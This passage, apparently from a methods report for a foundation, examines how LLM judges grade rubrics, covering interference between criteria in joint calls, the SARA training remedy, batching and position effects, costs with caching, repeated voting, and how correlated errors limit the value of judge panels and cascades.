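One possible cause is that the judge can read its earlier analyses as it writes later ones. In ten ResearchQA replies, Qwen3-14B placed 16.8% of its attention (the weight a model gives to each part of the preceding text) on its analysis of the first criterion while writing its analysis of the second. If the foundation's judge starts with a harsh paragraph about sources, that paragraph may affect its verdict on clarity.

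### How changes add up across criteria

A small change in individual verdicts can affect most reports. If each verdict has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, and the verdicts change independently, the chance that all ten stay the same is

0.887¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

The observed share for Qwen3-32B was 0.36. One reason for the difference is that some conversations had fewer than ten criteria, and so fewer chances for a verdict to change. If verdicts changed independently, a rubric of eight or nine criteria would give a share of 0.36.

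Changed verdicts may also cluster in the same reports. With ten verdicts per report and 88.7% agreement, an average of 1.13 verdicts change per report. The share of reports with no changes could be anywhere from zero, if the changes are spread as evenly as possible, to 88.7%, if they are concentrated in as few reports as possible.

The study also graded random sets of two, four and eight criteria, which makes it possible to check how well the assumption of independence works. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench:

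| Criteria in the call | Verdicts unchanged | All unchanged, if independent | All unchanged, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 61% | 60% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37% | 35% |

The predictions are close, so clustering probably explains little of the gap between 0.30 and 0.36. Agreement on single verdicts also barely falls between two criteria and eight. On HealthBench, most of the interference is therefore already present with two criteria, and longer rubrics mainly add more verdicts that could change. For graded scores on ResearchQA, however, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

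By the same arithmetic, a judge that is right on 95% of verdicts gets all ten verdicts right for only about 60% of reports if its errors are independent. This matters a great deal if a report must meet every criterion to pass, but less for a ranking by total score, because some changes in verdicts cancel out. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's total scores from separate and joint grading had a correlation of 0.91, although only 25% of the answers kept the same score on every criterion.

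### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* proposes a remedy called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which trains a judge to grade a whole rubric as it would grade each criterion alone. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The judge receives a conversation with its criteria in random order, sometimes with unrelated criteria added. It writes an analysis and a verdict for each one.
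2. A program separates the analyses from the verdicts and formatting.
3. A copy of the judge, called the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. At every point in the analysis, it calculates how likely each possible next token is.
4. The judge calculates the same probabilities with the whole rubric in its prompt, and training moves them toward the teacher's.
5. A second adjustment keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the teacher would write with the whole rubric in view.
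6. The teacher's parameters move 0.1% of the way toward the judge's, so the reference changes only slowly.

The training procedure minimises the sum of the two differences:

loss = difference on the analyses + 0.4 × difference on the verdicts and formatting

Without the second term, the judge stopped producing properly structured answers within tens of training steps. The training changes the analysis, which is supposed to move the joint verdict toward the separate one, but it does not push the verdict directly.

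On ResearchQA, SARA raised Qwen3-8B's agreement between separate and joint scores from 77.4% to 91.4%, and the share of answers with every score unchanged from 22% to 59%. Training on ResearchQA also helped on other datasets, raising Qwen3-14B's agreement on FLASK from 72.2% to 82.0%. The gains on HealthBench were smaller, and Qwen3-32B did not improve there. Its agreement went from 88.7% to 88.1%, and the share of conversations with every verdict unchanged stayed at 36%.

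SARA uses separate verdicts as its reference, but they are not necessarily right. Before training, the joint HealthBench verdicts of both 8-billion-parameter models agreed with GPT-4.1, a stronger judge, more often than their separate verdicts did. For Qwen3-8B, agreement was 77.3% in joint calls and 72.9% in separate ones. After SARA, its joint agreement fell to 73.1%, so training probably made this judge less accurate, though more consistent. Llama-3.1-8B's joint agreement rose from 72.6% to 75.5%, and the larger models changed little. Because GPT-4.1 is also an AI judge, these comparisons cannot establish which verdicts were correct.

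Other criteria can also provide useful context. A judge that has just listed the years a report covers may more easily notice that a source is too old. SARA cannot distinguish this help from interference and trains the judge to ignore both.

SARA requires access to a model's parameters, so the foundation could not apply it to a commercial judge that it can only send requests to. It also made answers longer, raising Qwen3-32B's average HealthBench output from 466 to 762 tokens, which cancels some of the savings from joint calls. The training was less effective for judges that reason at length before answering. The share of ResearchQA answers with every score unchanged rose from 22% to 29% for Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode, compared with 23% to 52% without that mode. Before training, reasoning had not reduced interference.

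### Joint calls against human labels

Comparing a judge with itself shows that its verdicts change, but not whether they get worse. Peng and colleagues tested whether they get worse by comparing them with the human verdicts in a fifth of RuVerBench. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy four judges gained or lost when they graded several criteria per call instead of one.

| Judge | Reports, 2 criteria | Reports, 4 criteria | Coding logs, 2 criteria | Coding logs, 4 criteria | Coding logs, 5 criteria |
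|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

The losses on research reports were small. Five of the six judges did worse with three criteria per call than with four, so differences of a few points are probably noise. On coding logs, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria. A 30-point loss would take a judge from the eighties to about 50, the score for random verdicts.

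Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater length of the logs, where the evidence is scattered across tool calls, edits and repairs. A judge with five criteria has to find five such sets of evidence in one pass. Formatting may also account for some of the loss, because the researchers substituted a random verdict when a program could not read a judge's answer, and one malformed answer to a joint call could affect several criteria. The direction of the losses is clear, but their exact sizes are uncertain because the sample had few unmet coding criteria.

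*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that judges are more accurate when they grade one criterion at a time. Each of the 3,486 items in its benchmark pairs a chatbot reply with a criterion. The researchers found that separate grading and written reasoning together reduced the differences between judges.

The benchmark's design favours separate grading, however, because many of its reference labels were themselves produced that way. Four judges first graded each full list of criteria in one call, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The judges then graded those criteria one at a time and gave reasons. They agreed unanimously on 2,034, and those verdicts became the reference labels. Two stronger models settled another 1,452 after reading the judges' reasons. Two people checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85%.

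Also, not all of the 2,034 criteria are evidence that interference was removed. The researchers had selected criteria on which the judges disagreed in one round, and some of those disagreements would have disappeared in any second round.

### Limits on simultaneous instructions

Research on how well models follow many instructions at once only indirectly supports splitting grading into smaller calls. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) had models write code under several style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five other rules. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 97% and 2%.

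The decline may be sudden. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier work that gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include in a text. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of keywords, then got worse quickly.

These models had to follow the rules, while a judge only has to check them. When a model writes code, following one rule can make another harder to follow, as when descriptive variable names make lines longer. The foundation's criteria do not conflict like this, because a verdict on clarity does not prevent a correct verdict on sources. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 are also old models. The results are a reason to test a rubric of 50 or 100 criteria before putting it in one call, but they do not show how many criteria a judge can safely grade at once.

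### Verdicts on individual steps

An evaluator may need to know which step of a worked solution or an agent's log met or broke a criterion. In training, for example, a single reward for a whole solution can reinforce mistakes. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined about 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems. They found that 18.2% of steps were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong one.

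Their method therefore rewards steps individually. A judge, GPT-OSS-20B, receives the solution and its whole rubric in one call. For each criterion, it outputs whether the solution satisfies the criterion and the number of the most relevant step. The step number is 0 if the criterion concerns the whole solution and −1 if no step is relevant.

To check the judge, two of the researchers graded 664 criteria across 100 solutions. In 89.3% of cases, the judge agreed with them on whether the solution satisfied the criterion (kappa 0.76). When the judge and the researchers both named a step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time. If the two kinds of agreement were independent, the judge would match the researchers on both in about 72% of those cases (0.893 × 0.807).

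When the judge graded ten solutions ten times each, its choices of step agreed at a rate of 0.997, compared with 0.983 for satisfaction. Its disagreements with people about steps therefore mostly recurred each time it graded. Some may not be errors, because a solution can set up a calculation in one step and finish it in the next, and either step could be the relevant one. Measuring how often two people choose the same step would show how much of the disagreement comes from such cases.

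Finding the step where a failure occurred is likely to be harder in agent logs. The 1,000 mathematics solutions had about five steps each, while some of the coding logs in RuVerBench have 180 turns. Two evaluators who agree that an agent broke a rule therefore have many more turns to choose from when deciding where it did so.

The alternative is to grade each step in its own call. In a separate analysis, Xie and colleagues had a judge check one step at a time and told it to assume that the earlier steps were correct. This prevents one early mistake from making every later step count as wrong. The judge still needs to see the earlier steps, because some criteria depend on them. For example, one RuVerBench criterion required an agent to read a file before editing it, and a judge that sees only the edit cannot tell whether the agent read the file first.

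Errors also add up across steps. If a judge grades 95% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it will grade every step correctly in only 36% of 20-step logs.

### Several reports in one call

When an evaluator grades several items in one call, its verdict on each item can depend on the others. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) graded each item in fifteen random batches and took the majority verdict, which still differed from the verdict on the item graded alone in 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions.

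They explain why a small influence can change many verdicts. Suppose the judge gives each report an underlying score and answers "met" if it is above a threshold. The neighbouring reports move that score slightly up or down. Most reports are too far from the threshold for this to matter, but the verdicts on those close to it can switch. The share that switches depends on the typical size of the movement, which is the square root of its variance.

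For example, suppose the scores follow a bell curve with the threshold in the middle. If the neighbours account for 1% of the variance in scores, about 4.5% of verdicts will differ between two random batches. If they account for 4%, about 9% will differ. The correlation between the two batches' scores would be 0.99 in the first case and 0.96 in the second, so someone who looked only at correlations would see almost no problem.

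Most of the influence came from the order of the neighbours and the item's own place in the batch. The choice of neighbours accounted for 11% to 22% of the variance. Grading the same batch in several orders and taking a vote can average out the effects of order, but not the effect of which reports are in the batch. Xie and Alanwar found that voting over nine orders still left 52% to 60% of the changed verdicts. This is partly because the number of changed verdicts scales roughly with the square root of the variance. Even if voting removed every effect of order, the remaining 11% to 22% of the variance would leave about 33% to 47% of the changes.

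An item's position in a batch can also affect its score systematically. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared relevance scores for search passages graded in batches and one at a time. GPT-4o's scores were similar either way, but Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro gave much lower scores in batches to every passage except those at the very front. Splitting the list into smaller batches created a new peak at the start of each one. If the foundation graded its reports in batches of ten, always in the same order, reports 1, 11, 21 and so on might have an advantage. Shuffling the reports would stop the same ones from benefiting each time, but the verdicts would still depend on the batch.

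Very large batches fail more obviously. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found that every model tested got noticeably worse above 200 items per prompt, and that performance nearly collapsed above 1,000. Reordering the items had little effect on the overall success rate. This is compatible with Xie and Alanwar's results, because a new order can change which items the model gets wrong without changing how many.

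There is little direct evidence on whether a judge's score for one report shifts its score for the next. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests a related case, in which the judge sees a score for an earlier version of the same answer. The judge scored answers from 0 to 5 under three conditions: with no revision history, with the history but no earlier score, and with both. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random, so a judge that scored each answer independently should have given the same average in all three conditions.

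The middle condition makes it possible to separate two effects:

total shift = shift from the revision history + shift from the earlier score

The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the judge's independence. But all of those scores were below 4, so the experiment did not test whether a very high score would raise the next one. It also did not establish that a score for a different report would have the same effect. The foundation can avoid any such effect between reports by starting each one in a new call with no earlier verdicts.

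### Cost and accuracy for 200 reports

Cost does not rise in proportion to the number of calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the cost of two judges that graded the same material both ways. Luna cost $1.84 with separate calls and $1.01 with whole-rubric calls, a ratio of 1.82. DeepSeek cost $3.12 and $2.00, a ratio of 1.56. A judge writes something about every criterion either way, and that output makes up a large part of the cost.

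Prompt caching also narrows the gap. Providers charge less when a prompt starts with text they have recently processed, so including the report can cost less in the second call than in the first. Without caching, the ratios would have been 2.36 for Luna and 1.83 for DeepSeek.

For the foundation, suppose a report and its source passages take up 10,000 tokens, each criterion takes 150, and the judge writes 150 tokens per verdict. Suppose also that an output token costs five times as much as an uncached input token, and a cached input token costs a tenth as much as an uncached one. The table sets the cost of whole-rubric calls without caching at 1.

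| Arrangement | Calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion, one report | 2,000 | 20.3 million | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| Ten criteria, one report | 200 | 2.3 million | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Ten criteria, ten reports | 20 | 2.0 million | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without caching, separate calls cost far more than in the two-judge comparison because the reports are long and the judge reads each one ten times. To benefit from caching, the staff have to put the report before the criterion in the prompt. They should also wait for the first call on each report to finish before sending the other nine, since simultaneous calls may all be charged at full price.

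Putting ten reports in one call saves almost nothing, because the judge still has to read every report and the rubric, the only part that isn't repeated, is short. Caching the rubric gives the same saving with one report per call, which is close to what Xie and Alanwar recommend for ambiguous items. Grading ten reports per call would therefore give the foundation less dependable verdicts for no real benefit.

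The choice between grading each criterion in a separate call and grading the whole rubric in one is less clear. If the foundation's judge behaved like Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, about 226 of the 2,000 verdicts would differ between the two methods, and only 60 to 70 of the 200 reports would get the same ten verdicts from both. But tests on RuVerBench's research reports, which are similar in length to the foundation's, found little loss of accuracy with up to four criteria per call, though they did not try all ten.

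The staff could settle the matter with a small trial. They could grade 20 reports both ways, which gives 200 pairs of verdicts, and ask the specialist to decide only the pairs that differ, since matching pairs cannot favour either arrangement. At Qwen3-32B's rate, about 23 pairs would differ. If the specialist sided with the separate verdict in 18 of the 23, the extra cost would probably be worthwhile. If it was 13, the staff could reasonably choose the cheaper arrangement.

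If the foundation later grades its research assistant's action logs, it should start with separate calls, because RuVerBench's losses on coding logs were large. Ten calls about a 50,000-token log would use 500,000 input tokens, but with caching they would cost about as much as 95,000 uncached tokens.

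## Repeating a judgment and adding more judges

The foundation can pay for extra calls to the same judge or to other judges, then take the majority verdict. Voting removes errors that vary from one vote to the next, but not errors that every vote repeats.

Suppose a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of error on every run, the majority of three runs will be wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. But if the judge gets the same 200 of the foundation's 2,000 verdicts wrong on every run, the error rate stays at 10% however many times the foundation runs it. Real judges fall between these two cases.

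### How often a judge repeats itself

*Rating Roulette* measured self-consistency by running each of three open models as judges three times with the same prompts. The judges decided whether news summaries were consistent with their source articles, and chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs, then balanced accuracy against human labels on the summaries.

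| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Even Qwen3-32B made the same choice in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. These are older models, but a newer one was also inconsistent. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 criteria, most of them graded.

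An obvious remedy is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each token. Setting it to 0 gives greedy decoding. The accuracy losses in the last column are only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the typical variation between single runs, though *Rating Roulette* concludes that greedy decoding hurts accuracy. Removing randomness appears to make a judge more repeatable without making it noticeably better or worse. The option isn't always available, since Luna's temperature is fixed at 1.

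Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how temperature affects repeatability. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The flip rate is the share of runs that went against the judge's own majority. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced it from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

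Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the way providers run their models, such as processing requests in batches. The order of the answers may be another cause, because the main experiment shuffled it between runs. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50% even with no randomness, and one question still had a flip rate of 50% at temperature 0.

Flip rates also understate how often two runs disagree. If 20% of runs go against the majority, two runs chosen at random will differ about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

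### Where extra votes stop helping

On average, a single run in Yagubyan's study matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough to match it 90% of the time, and 11 were enough for 95%. The number of runs needed varied widely between questions. On the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%, three runs were enough for 95%. On the other 15 questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

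These figures show how quickly repeated votes settle on a judge's usual answer, which may be wrong. The pairs were also unusually close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so for some questions, neither answer may have been better. If the foundation's judge splits almost evenly on a criterion, staff would do better to clarify its wording or read the report than to collect 50 votes.

Peng and colleagues checked repeated votes against human verdicts. Six judges graded a fifth of RuVerBench nine times at temperature 1. The table shows how much balanced accuracy changed compared with a single vote, averaged over the six judges.

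| Votes | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| 5 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| 7 | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| 9 | +0.7 | +1.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the first three votes, and almost all of it from the first five. The gains on reports are small with any number of votes. If the foundation's judge improved by 0.4 points, 4,000 extra verdicts would correct about eight errors.

The reason for the plateau is that a judge's chance of being right differs between criteria. If that chance is p, the majority of k votes is right with probability

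P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k votes are right.

| Chance that one vote is right | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 10% | 3% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Voting pushes the result on each criterion toward the judge's most frequent answer, which helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of its nine runs on 19.8% of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five 4.4%. A majority of nine was never right, because Peng and colleagues selected the criteria that most of the nine runs got wrong. This judge's overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes and fell by 3.6 with nine. The fall may be noise,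 because the sample had few unmet criteria, but the formula shows how voting can lower the score.

### The effective number of judges

The main argument for a panel is that other judges may not share one judge's fixed mistakes. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated runs. Suppose five judges each err on 10% of the foundation's 2,000 verdicts. Their majority verdict would be wrong about 17 times (0.9%) if their errors were independent, and 200 times (10%) if they shared every error.

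To find out where a real panel falls between these extremes, an evaluator needs verdicts that people have checked. Each judge gets a 1 for every wrong verdict and a 0 for every right one, and the evaluator calculates the correlation between each pair of judges. If the average correlation is ρ, the effective number of judges in a panel of k is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as little as the panel's. The denominator has the same form as in the Spearman–Brown formula, where a higher ρ means a more reliable panel because ρ measures agreement on real differences between items. Here ρ measures shared errors, so a higher value makes the panel less reliable. As the panel grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it, so with a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

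The formula does not give the majority's error rate, which also depends on how the errors cluster. The table uses a simple case in which all the judges give the same answer, right or wrong, on some criteria and err independently on the rest. Each judge alone is wrong 10% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of five judges | Majority of five wrong | Effective number of nine judges | Majority of nine wrong |
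|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.9% | 9.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 2.7% | 3.5 | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5% | 2.1 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |

Even at a correlation of 0.4, five judges more than halve the error rate in this example. Four more judges add almost nothing.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Two similar datasets gave 2.4 and 2.5, and a set of paired chatbot answers gave 2.0.

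Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy gained at most 0.2 points.

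Some of this correlation may come from the material. Kohli counts any departure from the majority of 100 people as an error, even on sentences that people read in different ways. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones. Kohli also estimates that shared difficulty explains just 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. For that estimate, Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, which misses sentences that are easy for people and hard for models.

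*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports somewhat more independence between judges. On paired chatbot answers, ten open models provided as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which implies an average correlation of about 0.2. On two other datasets, the equivalents were 3.4 and 2.9 judges. The study also shows that a statistical test on all 1,000 votes from ten judges comparing 100 pairs overstates how certain the result is. This is another reason for the foundation to draw whole reports, with every judge's verdicts, when it calculates a confidence interval.

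### Errors shared by different kinds of judge

If language models share errors because they work in similar ways, a different kind of judge might make different errors. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. These models receive a criterion and its permitted answers and return a probability for each answer, without writing any text.

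The comparison used three inexpensive LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge had to make the same 5,003 verdicts, in nine datasets from seven benchmarks that people had already graded. Two datasets, one of chemistry answers and one of HealthBench replies, had only met-or-unmet criteria, while the other seven mostly used graded scales.

The decision models did well against the LLM judges. Each was compared with an LLM judge 27 times, once for each combination of judge and dataset. Jev was significantly more accurate in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. For the Decider, those counts were eight and five. Jev's verdicts cost about six cents in total. Luna cost 29 times as much, DeepSeek 66 times and Gemini 325 times.

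On all seven graded datasets, though, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The table gives the average quadratic-weighted kappa for Jev and the three LLM judges. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Dataset | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
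| Dialogue turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a given topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in a given character | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Noisy labels could also produce this pattern, so it does not prove that the judges share mistakes. On four of the six datasets with several raters, the judges matched the labels better than one rater matched the others, so those labels were noisy. Noise cannot explain the pattern on the learner essays, where people agreed much better. The human labels put 36.3% of the essay scores at the top two levels, while Jev and the LLM judges used those levels at most 4.2% of the time.

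Rao and Callison-Burch therefore looked at individual errors. They took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about from each graded dataset, 84 in total. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on the same material, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the expected share would have been 50.3%.

That baseline is high because it already includes matches that occur because both judges are strict. Suppose Jev scores an essay 3 for grammar and the human label is 4. The baseline is how often Luna gives a 3 to other essays whose grammar label is 4. If Luna usually scores a point too low, it will often match Jev for that reason alone, so only matches above the baseline rate are evidence that the judges make the same errors on particular items.

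Similarly, the LLM judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors.

But the 96.0% figure comes from an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors, the repeat rate exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 points on six datasets and by 9 points on the learner essays. Human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident errors from datasets with several raters, so some of those "errors" may be defensible verdicts that a narrow majority of raters rejected.

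### Cascades from a cheap judge to an expensive one

Shared errors also limit cascades, in which a cheap judge grades every item and passes the ones it is least confident about to a more expensive judge. A cascade is more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge keeps enough items that it grades correctly and the expensive judge would get wrong. With Jev as the first judge, no graded dataset had more than 14 such items.

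Rao and Callison-Burch replayed such cascades from the recorded verdicts. They set the confidence threshold on half of the material and tested it on the other half. With Jev first, the largest gain over the most accurate single judge was 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than that judge on six of the nine datasets. Even when they used the right answers to choose the threshold, no cascade starting with Jev and using the inexpensive judges gained more than 2.7 points in any test.

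On seven datasets, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost. On HealthBench, the cascade cost 16% as much as that judge. The graded items were at most 1,114 words, so a foundation with long reports would need to test whether it would see similar savings.

Taking the median verdict of several judges did no better. It never beat the most accurate judge by a statistically significant margin.

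### Low overlap among three strong judges

Peng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. On RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. They conclude that failures depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion.

Whether these figures are low depends on how much overlap independent errors would produce. Peng and colleagues do not give a formula, but overlap usually means the number of errors both judges make divided by the number at least one makes. The judges' balanced accuracies imply error rates on reports of roughly 5.3% for Gemini, 8.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.3% for Claude. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 erred independently, both would be wrong on about 0.46% of the criteria (0.053 × 0.086) and at least one on 13.4%, for an overlap of 3.4%. The table shows the average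 overlap across the three pairs under this definition and another possible one.

| Possible definition | Reports, if independent | Reports, observed | Coding logs, if independent | Coding logs, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors as a share of the errors either judge makes | 3.7% | 16.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| Shared errors as a share of one judge's errors | 7.4% | 16.1% | 13.0% | 20.6% |

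By either definition, the judges share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. These estimates assume that each judge errs equally often on met and unmet criteria. If all three erred only on unmet criteria, independent errors would overlap more, but still by less than 16.1% on reports. On coding logs, the expected overlap would rise to 15% by the usual definition and 26% by the other, so the evidence of shared errors there depends on which definition Peng and colleagues used.

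The two studies are therefore compatible. By the usual definition of overlap, each of these judges repeats about 29% of another's errors on reports and 35% on coding logs. That is about 20 points above chance, within the range of 19 to 34 points for all of Jev's errors on six datasets. By the other definition, the overlap is about 8 points above chance, and the strong judges are more independent than the inexpensive ones.

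The usual definition implies that the judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.2, which makes the three judges about as informative as two independent ones. Their majority would be wrong on 2% to 6% of the report criteria, depending on how often all three err together. Gemini, the best of the three, is wrong on about 5% by itself, so the panel might be better or slightly worse than Gemini alone.

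### Subjective and checkable criteria

RuVerBench's criteria have definite answers, while many of the graded scales in the decision-model study depend on opinion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of criterion on the same material. Five AI judges and three people scored 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. Task quality covered requirements a grader could verify, while the study treated linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content) as subjective.

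The first three columns of figures are average correlations from the study. The last two are projections of how well the average of very many judges, or of very many people, would correlate with one more person.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | One judge, one person | Many judges, one person | Many people, one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
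| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

A judge agrees with a person only 58% as well as two people agree with each other on linguistic acceptability, compared with 66% on hallucinations and 88% on task quality. The judges are therefore much closer to people on task quality, the checkable criterion, but they are no more independent of one another there than on hallucinations. On both, agreement between two judges is 0.11 higher than agreement between a judge and a person.

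The projections come from the correlation between a person and the average of K judges:

r_K = r_JP × √K / √(1 + (K − 1) × r_JJ)

Here r_JP is the correlation between one judge and one person, and r_JJ is the correlation between two judges. The formula assumes that all judges are about equally good and use a similar range of scores. For linguistic acceptability, five judges would raise the correlation from 0.21 to 0.30, but an unlimited number would not take it past 0.35. Averaging removes each judge's quirks and leaves what the judges have in common, which is only partly what people care about. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that combining judges moved the scores toward the judges' shared view, not the human one.

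Only one criterion in this comparison was checkable. The two groups are also not clearly separated, because whether an answer contains invented facts is hardly a matter of taste. Some of the judges were older models, such as GPT-4.

### When a panel is worth its cost

A better judge often helps more than extra votes. On RuVerBench's coding logs, GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B, while repeated voting never raised any judge's score by more than 4.5 points. Before paying for three judges, the foundation should therefore check whether one stronger judge would cost less.

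A panel is more useful when nobody knows which judge is best. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on the first set of sentences, against 71.8% for the best judge, and was 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best judge on the two similar datasets. But identifying the best judge required the human labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so using the panel was on average 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random. A panel also limits the damage when one judge grades its own output.

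Disagreement within a panel shows which verdicts people should check. In Kohli's study, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs of sentences and wrong on 9.1% of those. They split on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on 36.9% of them. Sending every split case to a person would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but that person would have had to read about two-thirds of the pairs. The foundation should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

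A small set of checked verdicts can show whether a panel is likely to help. Suppose the specialist grades all ten criteria on 40 reports, and two judges are each wrong on 40 of the 400 verdicts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four of the same verdicts. If both are wrong on eight, the correlation between their errors is 0.11, and three such judges would be worth about 2.5 independent ones. If both are wrong on 25, the correlation is 0.58, and three would be worth only 1.4. The staff should make this calculation separately for each important criterion. On the criterion about sources, the foundation's first two judges made the same 14 errors, so together they were worth one judge.

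If the foundation does use three judges, it can call the third only when the first two disagree, because a third met-or-unmet verdict cannot change the majority when the first two match. If the first two agree on 90% of criteria, this takes an average of 2.1 verdicts per criterion instead of 3. The same method works for three runs of one judge.

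## Checking a judge against human graders

To check a judge without regrading all 2,000 verdicts, the foundation's staff have qualified people independently grade a sample, called the reference set.

### Drawing the sample

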